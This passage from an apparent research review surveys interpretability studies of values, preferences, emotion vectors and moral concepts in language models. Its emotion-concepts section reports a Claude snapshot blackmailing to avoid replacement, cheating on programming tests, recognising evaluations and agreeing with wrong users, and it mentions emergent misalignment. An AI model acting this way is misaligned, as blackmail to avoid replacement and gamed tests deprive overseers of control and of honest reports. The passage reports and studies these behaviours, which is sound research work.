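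The researchers then tried to make the models act on the probe's ranking by steering along the directions the probe reads, but this had little consistent effect on the models' choices. The earlier "cat" and "happy" example makes this less surprising, because there the best vector for reading a concept differs from the one that writes it.

So they learned a writing vector from examples, a method they call Natural Value Transport. In Grid, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. For each pair they recorded the change in the four decoded values, Δ*v*, and the change in the activations, Δ*h*. They then fitted a matrix *B* so that *B*Δ*v* came as close as possible to Δ*h*. To favour a move, they chose the change in values that would favour it, multiplied that change by *B* and added the result to the activations.

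This shifted the models' preferences towards the better-ranked option more reliably, especially in late layers. Random vectors of the same length did not, and neither did versions with the learned relationship scrambled. Using the method throughout an episode improved every model's results.

| Model | Grid: success rate | WebShop: average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% to 30% | 0.473 to 0.501 |
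| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% to 64% | 0.417 to 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59% to 68% | 0.358 to 0.452 |

The Grid figures come from 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B is six maps. Luo and colleagues also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the probe's best legal move, which may account for some of the improvement. The learned vectors may also encode more than value. Blocking a cell changes both the route lengths and the prompt's description of that cell, so the vector could work by making the model respond as if an obstacle were in its way.

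Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap in their key-and-door grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They measured how much value the chosen move lost compared with the best move, given the position that a probe had decoded. The average loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned in writing to 0.268 afterwards, even though the model's position became harder to decode. When they replaced the written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, the model's move changed to match the new reasoning, while editing the activations had limited effect. But they estimated the values by fitting them to the model's own moves, and the fit predicted fewer than half of those moves, so some of the apparent loss may reflect errors in the fitted values.

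### Does the probe work out the value itself?

Luo and colleagues' conclusion holds only if the model itself computed the values that the probe reads. The values in Grid depend only on the model's position, the goal and the known map, all of which are given in the prompt. Another linear probe recovered the status of 96 to 98 percent of the cells from the activations of the larger Qwen model and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe for value could therefore take a weighted sum of facts such as "the goal is to the right" and "the cell on the right is blocked". That sum would rank many moves correctly even if the model had never compared them.

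Luo and colleagues compared their probe with a rule that moves towards the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe did well even when the model needed a detour, where the rule fails. But a weighted sum of facts about obstacles could also beat the rule. A stricter control would train the same kind of linear probe directly on the map, the position and the goal. If this second probe ranked the moves as well as the one trained on activations, the high scores would not be evidence that the model had evaluated anything.

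There is some evidence that it had. A linear probe at a single point in the prompt could predict the distance to the goal from every cell on the board, including cells behind obstacles. The map is in the prompt from the start, but the predictions became much more accurate in the middle and later layers, so the layers must be rearranging the map into a form closer to distances. This could be a useful step in planning a route even if the model doesn't go on to compare its four moves.

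The probe for value neurons has a related problem. It is non-linear and has 1,024 hidden units, so it has some capacity to compute an estimate of its own. It was also trained on the model's actual results, and could have learned that long geometry problems usually end in failure. It could then predict the model's failures correctly even if the model itself had no estimate of success. Restricting the probe to 1 percent of the coordinates limits how much it can compute, but those coordinates might still contain signs of difficulty.

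The value axis avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues obtained it by taking the difference between averages from games about wording, so it can't have learned which maths problems Qwen gets wrong. When its readings follow Qwen's confidence on those problems, the information must come from Qwen. The axis may still mix success with tidiness or other properties, but steering along it changes how confident the model is and whether it keeps going, as changing a success estimate should.

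These studies give good evidence that Qwen3-8B has an internal estimate of how well it is doing, and that this estimate affects its persistence. They give much weaker evidence that models choose between actions by comparing values. An interchange experiment could strengthen the first conclusion. Researchers would take two half-finished solutions with different readings, one sound and one doubtful, and copy only the activation's component along the value axis from the doubtful one to the sound one. This would keep the reading within its natural range. If the model then abandoned the sound solution about as often as it normally abandons a doubtful one, it would be using the reading as information about success.

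The gap between values and choices also matters for theories of algorithm formation. Once researchers knew how the modular addition network stored numbers, they could work out the rest of its procedure, because later steps used those numbers to produce the answer. In Grid, a probe ranked the moves almost perfectly, yet the models chose a move other than the top-ranked one a third of the time or more. A theory of how training produces values that a probe can read would explain little about how the models act unless it also explained which later steps use those values.

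## Preferences, emotions and moral concepts inside language models

Researchers have to check a preference representation against what the model chooses, so they first have the model choose between many pairs of options, and then they fit its choices to a single scale.

### Turning choices into a scale

The usual method comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each option a number μ, called its utility, and assumes that

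P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and 2 gives 98 percent. Suppose a model picks a poem over a table 84 percent of the time, and the table over a tax form 84 percent of the time. The poem is two units above the tax form, so the model should pick it over the form 98 percent of the time. If it picks the poem only half the time, no set of utilities fits all three results. How well the utilities fit therefore measures how consistent the choices are.

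In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models with a version of this method that also gives each option its own amount of random variation. The options were 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

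The fitted utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. More capable models were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.76 between this accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, made up less than 1 percent of the triples sampled from the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

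Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems, and report disturbing examples, including cases where a model ranked AI systems above people. Researchers disagree about whether such rankings hold when the questions are reworded. Even a value system that fit a model's choices perfectly would show only that the choices are regular, as are the flips of the loaded coin in the previous section.

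They also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations it produced. The probes' accuracy was near chance in a Llama model with one billion parameters and almost matched that of the fitted scale in one with 70 billion. This passes the first test of representation, that researchers can read the property from the activations. But a probe can pass this test by detecting only the type of outcome. If a model usually chooses scientific discoveries, a detector for science will predict many of its choices.

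### A direction for preferred tasks

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an attempt to separate the two explanations in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Here the options were tasks, and the model had to carry out the one it chose. The researchers used 10,000 tasks, from ordinary user requests to competition maths and harmful requests, and compared each task about 15 times. When they repeated the procedure three times, the new utilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. Gemma favoured maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

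They then trained a linear probe on activations from halfway through the network, taken when Gemma had read a single task and was about to reply. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the utilities, and the probe picked the preferred task in 77 percent of pairs. To see how much of the probe's performance came from recognising topics, they trained probes on eleven topics and tested them on a twelfth.

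| What the probe read | Correlation on unseen topics |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma's activations | 0.82 |
| The base model's activations | 0.63 |
| A text embedding of the task | 0.35 |

The embedding describes the task without using anything from Gemma, so the content of the tasks explains some of the preferences but probably not most of them. The embedding came from a small model, and a richer description might predict them better. The base model's probe lost much more accuracy than Gemma's on new topics, and the gap was widest on harmful requests, security, maths and coding, which are areas that post-training concentrates on. A score of 0.63 is harder to interpret for a base model, because it has no fixed assistant that could hold these preferences.

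A more direct test is to change the preference and keep the task the same. If the probe only detects cheese, telling Gemma "You hate cheese" shouldn't change the probe's reading on a task about cheese. The researchers wrote 16 such prompts, each giving Gemma a love or dislike of one of eight topics that the probe had not been trained on. On tasks about those topics, the change in the probe's reading correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task. The correlation was still 0.88 when they set preferences against each other, for example by telling Gemma to love cheese and hate maths and then offering it a maths problem about cheese.

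The researchers also tested subtler prompts, using pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character either an interest or an aversion. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50.

The results were less even when Gemma played characters whose tastes followed from their personalities.

| Character | Correlation between the probe's predictions and the character's utilities |
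| --- | --- |
| A practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| An aesthete who finds maths repulsive | 0.73 |
| A villain | 0.38 |
| A sadist | −0.16 |

The sadist's favourite tasks were harmful requests. A direction that recorded only how much the current character wants a task should have worked for the sadist too. The failure suggests that the probe also responds to something fixed about the tasks, such as how harmful they are. Harmfulness predicts what the default assistant avoids, but it gives wrong predictions for a character who enjoys harm. A probe trained on the villain's choices predicted the sadist's with a correlation of 0.68, so the characters seem to share some structure that the default assistant's choices don't isolate. Training on a mix of characters raised the average correlation from 0.49 with one character to 0.71 with four, even when the number of tasks stayed the same.

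The second test was whether changing the activations changes behaviour. The researchers took 300 pairs of tasks in which Gemma chose each task at least a fifth of the time. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. A push of 3 percent of the activations' usual length shifted the chance of choosing the favoured task by about 17 percentage points, while random directions had no effect on average. Gemma became incoherent when the push exceeded 5 percent. The same direction had no clear effect on its answers to open questions such as how it felt.

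A shift of 17 points on choices that were already close is a weak effect, as the researchers say. It may be weak because the direction that works best for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it, as Luo and colleagues found for the values of moves. A later version of the study, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), extends the probing to Qwen-3.5-122B.

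The evidence is suggestive on the third test, whether the model uses the state in its ordinary work. Without any intervention, the reading follows preferences that Gemma forms from a prompt, but the prompt could be changing the reading and the choice separately. Researchers could test this by copying the reading from a run in which Gemma is prompted to love cheese into one in which it is prompted to hate it, and checking whether its choice changes.

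### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that concepts of emotion also influence choices. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

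The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although the user sounded cheerful both times. The vectors vary mainly in pleasantness and intensity, as human ratings of emotions do. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because even a simple text embedding might show the same pattern.

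The vectors seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the words being read or written. They respond to the feelings of users and fictional characters as well as to those the assistant expresses. Readings taken just before a reply correlate with its emotional tone at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message. The researchers also trained a probe to look for a lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. It worked on their own dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

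To connect emotions with preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between the activities in every possible pair from a set of 64, then gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. On the usual chess scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 76 percent of the time.

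The reading for "blissful" on an activity correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and the reading for "hostile" at −0.74. The most extreme correlations among 171 vectors are bound to be somewhat inflated, so the steering results matter more. To steer the model, the researchers added an emotion vector to the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation (*r* = 0.85).

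These vectors pass the first two tests, but it's less clear that they represent preferences. The pushes were half as long as the average activation, far larger than the 3 percent in the Gemma study, and may have produced states that the model never enters without them. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data" could also make the activity seem like a different, more pleasant one, rather than make the model like the same activity more. The model also only stated which activity it would prefer, whereas Gemma had to do the task it chose.

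Smaller pushes, of 5 to 10 percent, had large effects on misaligned behaviour. In a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 did so in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. The researchers used the earlier snapshot because the final model recognised such tests too often to blackmail anyone. On programming tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when they suppressed "desperate" and about 70 percent when they added it. In one transcript where they had added it, the text gave no sign of desperation.

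Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so pleasantness alone can't explain these results. Pleasant emotions also don't always improve behaviour, since adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

There is also some evidence from runs without steering, where versions of the blackmail test with higher "desperate" readings in the prompt tended to produce more blackmail. But there were only six versions, and more pressure on the model could raise both the readings and the amount of blackmail.

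Post-training consistently raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" just before the model replied, and lowered those for "playful" and "spiteful". The researchers used the same vectors for the base and post-trained models, which assumes that post-training did not rotate the directions. The similar readings in the two models suggest that the directions mostly stayed the same.

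### Moral foundations

Value concepts, which represent human values as topics, are easier to find than preferences. Many studies of them use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that explains moral judgement in terms of a few basic concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes liberty.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a linear probe for each of these six concerns on OLMo base models. Each probe used 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic. All six were almost perfectly accurate, so Reblitz-Richardson compared their directions instead. The directions would coincide (cosine 1) if the model only detected that a text was about morality, and would be perpendicular (cosine near 0) if it represented the six concerns as unrelated.

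In the middle of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the average cosine between the moral directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The average for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, was only 0.013 in the same test. The moral directions therefore share something, but it may be emotional charge rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and the study did not include emotional sentences without moral content as a control.

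This arrangement formed early in training. The average cosine was 0.06 at the start, peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. A similar pattern appeared in a version of OLMo with a different architecture and in one with 7 billion parameters.

The evidence that the six concerns are the model's own categories is weaker. Moral Foundations Theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another, and Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of that division. The test had little power, however, since there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations without using the labels, the clusters barely matched the six concerns, scoring 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match.

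The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. The two directions for the same concern had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21, while directions for different concerns within the first dataset, found by the same method, had an average cosine of 0.41. The choice of dataset therefore mattered more than the choice of concern. Using only five scenarios per concern must have added noise, but a researcher who found a "care" direction in one set of sentences would have little reason to treat it as the model's general concept of care.

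Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested more models and also tried to steer them. They studied seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the assistant version of each. For each of five concerns, they built a vector from about 200 short scenarios and checked whether it separated moral texts from texts about ordinary social conventions. It did for every concern in every base model, but the average readings for the two groups differed by only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the readings follow a bell curve, even the largest difference means a moral text gets a higher reading than a conventional one only about 69 percent of the time.

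Post-training affected these vectors differently across models. It sharpened the separation for care in one Llama model and blurred it for all five concerns in one Qwen model.

Yu and colleagues then added the vectors while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. At the layer where steering worked best, the score for a concern rose steadily with the strength of the added vector in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Answers about political views also shifted as studies of people would predict. For example, emphasising loyalty, authority or sanctity goes with more conservative answers.

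These vectors pass the second test for a model's output about morality. Passing it isn't yet evidence of a preference, because a questionnaire item about loyalty already makes loyalty the topic.

### Good deeds and good grammar

The influence of a model's moral concept is easier to detect when it affects judgements that have nothing to do with morality. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) looked for this effect using 68 sentences that described good or bad deeds and had varying numbers of grammatical mistakes. For example, "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" describes a bad deed in correct English, while "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life" describes a good deed in ungrammatical English. People and models rated each sentence separately for morality and grammar.

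| Who rated the sentences | Correlation between moral and grammatical ratings |
| --- | --- |
| People | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 |

The last three models' grammar ratings partly followed morality. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen's grammar rating was −3.77 for a correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 for a correct sentence about paying for clean water. The models' moral ratings closely followed people's and did not depend on grammar.

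The same thing happened with prices. When Qwen rated objects by themselves, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the logarithm of their price. When the same objects appeared in the background of good and bad deeds, that correlation fell to 0.24, and the ratings instead had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the deed.

Cho and colleagues found a matching pattern in the activations. They subtracted averages over 48 contrasting pairs to get a moral direction and a grammatical direction in Qwen. At layer 21, the test sentences' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.75, although the sentences' morality and grammar were unrelated. Intervening on the moral direction corrected this confusion between morality and grammar.

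This comes closer to passing the third test than any other result on value concepts. The models made the mistake without any intervention, and changing one internal state corrected it, so the moral state was probably affecting the ratings in ordinary use. In some experiments, though, the researchers subtracted twice the moral component instead of just removing it, which reverses it, so that a good deed looks like a bad one. They chose this because it worked more consistently, but a reversed state is less natural than a neutral one.

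The finding also suggests that a direction built by contrasting good examples with bad ones may mix several kinds of good. This could explain why the value axis of Jiang and colleagues also responded to the readability of code. The newer and larger models in the comparison mostly kept moral and grammatical ratings separate, but Cho and colleagues could examine activations only in the open models.

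### Values in stories, decisions and instructions

A model could define courage well and still fail to recognise a brave act or to consider courage when making a decision. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested these abilities separately in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used ten values, including equality, curiosity, discipline and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 abstract passages, half of them relevant to it, and scored each token's relevance from 0 to 6. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these scores from the models' activations.

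The probes were trained only on abstract passages, but they also detected the values in stories and in the models' reasoning about decisions. A story about children deciphering an old diary could activate the curiosity probe without containing the word "curiosity". This is good evidence that the abstract and concrete cases share a direction, because a probe that relied on the vocabulary of definitions would have failed on the stories.

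Steering along the probes' directions changed both whether the models judged a story relevant to a value and which option they chose in a decision. Steering along the curiosity direction, for example, could push a model towards choosing a treasure hunt over a piano lesson. A change in choices is better evidence about preferences than a change in questionnaire answers, because the options don't have to mention the value. However, the same steering did not change the models' judgements about the abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors.

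The difference could simply come from how clear the questions were. The researchers left out stories for which a model's answer was already nearly certain, whereas an abstract passage on curiosity usually leaves little doubt about its subject, and steering changes uncertain answers more easily than near-certain ones. Comparing stories and abstract passages for which a model's answers were equally uncertain would test this. The probes pass the first test, and the second for stories and decisions, but the experiments don't test whether the models normally rely on these directions.

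In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models, mainly Qwen and Llama, use the same mechanisms to express values by default as they do when a prompt tells them to. They collected answers to 26,334 opening questions from real conversations, with and without an instruction to hold one of ten values, such as benevolence or power. For each value and condition, they subtracted the average activations over answers that didn't express the value from the average over answers that did. This gave each value an "intrinsic" vector from the answers without the instruction and a "prompted" vector from the answers with it.

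The two vectors pointed partly in the same direction in every layer, and some neurons contributed to both. Adding either one made the models express the value more strongly on questionnaires and in dilemmas. Vectors from English conversations also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

Han and colleagues isolated the distinct part of each vector by removing its component along the other. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (1, 1) and the prompted one is (2, 0), the intrinsic vector's distinct part is (0, 1). The distinct part of the intrinsic vectors made the vocabulary of answers more varied. The distinct part of the prompted vectors made the models follow instructions more closely, even in translation and in attempts to get around safety training. This effect may partly explain why prompted vectors were better for steering.

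Both kinds of vector pass the first two tests, but "intrinsic" may be too strong a word. Without an instruction, whether an answer expresses a value depends largely on the question. For example, a question about how to honour a family custom is more likely than one about a spreadsheet to get an answer that expresses respect for tradition. The intrinsic vector could therefore represent what the conversation was about, which would make it a value concept and not a sign of what the model favours. A fairer comparison would use different answers to the same question.

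The prompted vectors partly reflect instruction-following, and this could also be true of the Gemma study's results, since much of its best evidence came from prompts such as "You hate cheese". Those prompts could have changed Gemma's choices partly by making it follow an instruction. The probe itself is unlikely to detect only instructions to express a preference, because it learned from choices made without such prompts. However, the 17-point steering effect suggests that the probe's direction accounts for only part of how Gemma decides.

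## Whether these structures mean that a model has values

To have values in roughly the sense that people do, a model would need an internal state that evaluates its options and drives its choices. That state would also have to persist across contexts and belong to the model itself, not only to a character it plays. A model could meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

### Evaluating and choosing

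Many philosophers think that a desire is a state that evaluates something and drives behaviour. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI Research, wrote "Desire in AI", a chapter in a forthcoming Routledge handbook. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the chapter covers arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a study that Butlin supervised, cites the chapter for the view that desires are evaluative representations that drive behaviour, perhaps with some further properties. An evaluative representation is about how good something is for the system, while a descriptive one is about a fact. For example, someone can represent an ice cream as good or as cold.

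A habit can drive behaviour without any evaluation of what is good or bad. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, gives the example of someone who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning. An evaluation should instead lead to an action that suits it, such as repeating an enjoyable activity or avoiding a painful one. Butlin is discussing experiences that feel good or bad, but the requirement makes sense for desires too.

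On a rival view, behaviour alone could show that a model has desires, whatever its internal state. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The usual objection involves a tennis player who believes she is about to double-fault. The belief may make her do it, but she doesn't want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply that a desire has the *function* of producing the action, while the player's belief does not. This reply helps less with language models, because a network that predicts a refusal thereby writes one, and training shaped the prediction to do that. We therefore have to look inside the model to tell a preference from a prediction.

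The best evidence that a model meets these two conditions is in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which greatly strengthens the 17-point steering result from the earlier version of the study. The researchers found that steering works mainly in layers 17 to 26 of Gemma, before the layer where their probe reads preferences best. At layer 23, Gemma chose a task about 1 percent of the time when they steered against it and about 99 percent of the time when they steered toward it. Steering along random directions had no effect. But they could not steer Qwen-3.5-122B this way, although the probe predicted its preferences better than Gemma's. They also found several perpendicular directions that track preferences, so they don't claim to have found the only one.

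### Do consistent choices amount to values?

Mazeika and colleagues put more weight on consistency. If a model only repeated scattered opinions from its training data, we wouldn't expect its choices among hundreds of unrelated outcomes to fit a single ranking. They do fit one, and the fit is better in more capable models, which suggests that the choices have a common source. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

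Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Randomness, Not Representation* that trivial changes to a question can alter the preferences it measures. They gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers. In a second experiment, models compared job applications written in different cultural styles, and they favoured different styles when asked to give reasons before rating them.

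Khan and colleagues also re-tested the finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When the scale included a neutral midpoint, the model chose "No preference" in every comparison.

This is a serious problem for the claim about nationality, but it doesn't refute the broader claim. A habit of picking the first option can't explain the ranking that Mazeika and colleagues found, because they presented the options in both orders. A neutral answer also doesn't prove indifference. A person can sincerely say that all lives matter equally and still favour compatriots in an emergency. GPT-4o may also have learned that neutrality is the proper answer. A better test would use unequal numbers of people. A model that is indifferent to nationality and prefers to save more people should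 save eleven rather than ten, whichever countries they come from, even without a neutral option.

Models also respond to framing when they divide money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models favour equal splits, but that hiding the game's social context moves them towards maximising their own payoff. People's choices depend on framing too, so this alone doesn't rule out values. But anyone who claims a model has values should identify something that stays fixed when the wording changes.

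Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, claim to have found such a fixed core. In this September paper, they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on ten scales from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, such as power, tradition and self-direction. They placed about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on the same scales. Because a model's answers vary, they treated each model as a spread of points, with an average and a variance, and compared it with the spread of people in each country. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance between two bell curves. On a single scale, it is

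*W*² = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)²

where *μ* is the average and *σ* the standard deviation. If a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then *W*² is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 and the distance is about 0.32. Most of it comes from the difference in averages. The same was true of the real data, where averages accounted for about 92 percent of the squared distance. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the people of any country.

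Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic value system that is narrower than humanity's and lies at its edge. The gap between the models' average answers and people's is good evidence that models answer differently from people. The low variance in the models' answers is weaker evidence, because it compares one model's repeated answers with those of a whole population, and one person's repeated answers would also vary less than a country's. Part of their case that models resist correction comes from an emoji-prediction task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer. That could be a persistent error unrelated to values. The measure also uses only the models' answers, so it can't show whether an internal evaluation produced them.

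### Whether the values belong to a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model learns to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its training text, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the values that an assistant displays belong to that character. The network might produce the Assistant's choices without sharing its values, just as a novelist can write convincingly about a greedy man without being greedy.

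The idea explains some odd results. When researchers train a model to write insecure code, it may also start to express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad change disappears even with essentially the same answers, because a helpful character would also write insecure code when asked for it.

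Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* measured activity along Gemma's preference direction for harmful and harmless replies to matched requests. With Gemma as the default assistant, the reading was 4.52 points lower for the harmful replies. With a prompt that gave it an evil persona, the reading was 1.15 points higher for them. A probe trained on text embeddings of the same conversations rated the harmful replies lower in both cases, so the words of the conversation don't easily explain the reversal. Gemma seems to represent different characters' preferences on the same scale, even though the preferences themselves differ.

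The sharing is only partial. The probe trained on the default assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, which is low, though higher than the −0.15 correlation between the two characters' own preferences. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, almost nothing transferred in either direction. They also looked for a preference common to all the personas, as one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of one.

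Base models should help to test the theory, because they have learned to simulate characters but not yet to be the Assistant. A probe on Gemma's base model predicts the Assistant's preferences on unfamiliar topics, though less accurately. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations. The base model may represent what the current character values, and post-training may reuse that machinery for the Assistant. Or the base model may have only descriptive features that happen to correlate with being preferred, just as a system could represent "this action leads to food" without wanting food. The existing result fits both explanations, but researchers could distinguish them by giving the base model stories about two characters with opposite tastes. If the probe's score for the same task reversed between the stories, and steering along the probe's direction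 changed what each character chose, the first explanation would be much more likely.

There is better evidence that base models contain some of the structure of personas. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a study that recorded three models' activations in 275 roles, from librarian to demon. The main axis of difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant. Steering the base models towards the assistant end of this axis brought out helpful human characters and agreeable traits, so post-training probably didn't create the axis from nothing. This supports the persona selection model's account of where the Assistant comes from, but it doesn't show that the base model values anything.

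The main objection to the theory is that the network may also have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues leave this open, contrasting a network that merely simulates the Assistant with one that uses it as a mask. In a discussion of *the persona selection model* on LessWrong, a commenter asks what will happen when developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Rewards for completing long tasks might create goals that don't come from any character in the training text. The failure to find a common preference in Gemma is slight evidence against such goals in current models, but the test covered only seven personas in one fairly small model.

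Even if the theory is right, it may change only which entity has the values. Beckmann and Butlin ask whether a mental state in a language model would belong to the model, a single conversation, or a persona that recurs across conversations. They take recurring personas seriously because models seem to settle into a few of them and are hard to move out of them. An ordinary role is shallower, since the Assistant still refuses harmful requests when it plays a villain. If the Assistant is a stable persona with its own evaluations, we could reasonably say the Assistant has values and the network doesn't. This would make little difference to most users, who deal only with the Assistant.

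### Many influences or one system

The theories so far treat values as something like a single ranking. Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in 2022, instead describes them as many separate influences, or shards, that develop through reward during learning. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it formed and pushes towards particular actions. A person's shard for sweets might outweigh their other shards in front of a bakery but have no effect in a meeting. Likewise, a model might have a shard for helping that is active on most requests and one for caution that is active on medical requests.

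The clearest example is a small network that Turner and others studied in 2023. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing those channels.

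Shard theory's weakness is that one can describe almost any behaviour afterwards as a contest between influences. To confirm the theory in a language model, researchers would need to find separate internal states that are active in different contexts and favour different options. Removing one state should weaken its influence and leave the others intact. When two are active at once, the model's choice should depend on the strength of both. Researchers should also be able to trace each state to the kind of training that strengthened it.

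Gemma's preference direction looks like evidence against the theory, because a probe trained on some topics predicts preferences on others. But the direction could be the sum of many separate influences. Researchers could test this by suppressing whatever in earlier layers raises the reading on maths, for example, and checking whether the readings on fiction and cooking stay the same.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that many influences could become one system through value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Someone who dislikes lying, stealing and breaking promises might come to see all three as betrayals of trust, and then object to other betrayals that never bothered them before. A model could do the same with rules about particular requests. Training does sometimes replace many special cases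 with a general method, as it did in modular addition. But this may not happen with values, because a wrong sum raises the loss, while nothing obvious penalises a model for keeping many separate habits that all work.

The evidence closest to Ngo's idea is that more capable models have more consistent preferences. But this evidence comes from comparing different models, and a consistent ranking could still be a long list of separate preferences. Stronger evidence would come from checkpoints of a single model. If the idea is right, separate states for honesty, fairness and promises should appear early in training and later come to depend on a shared state. Removing that shared state should then disrupt all three.

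### Which stages of training change values

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's values change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released its data and every stage of its training. The study gave each version 43,960 queries that each set two of 265 values against each other, then ranked the values by how often the answers favoured them. It counts as a value any general consideration that influences an answer, such as playfulness or sensitivity to trauma, so a high rank doesn't show that the model has a desire.

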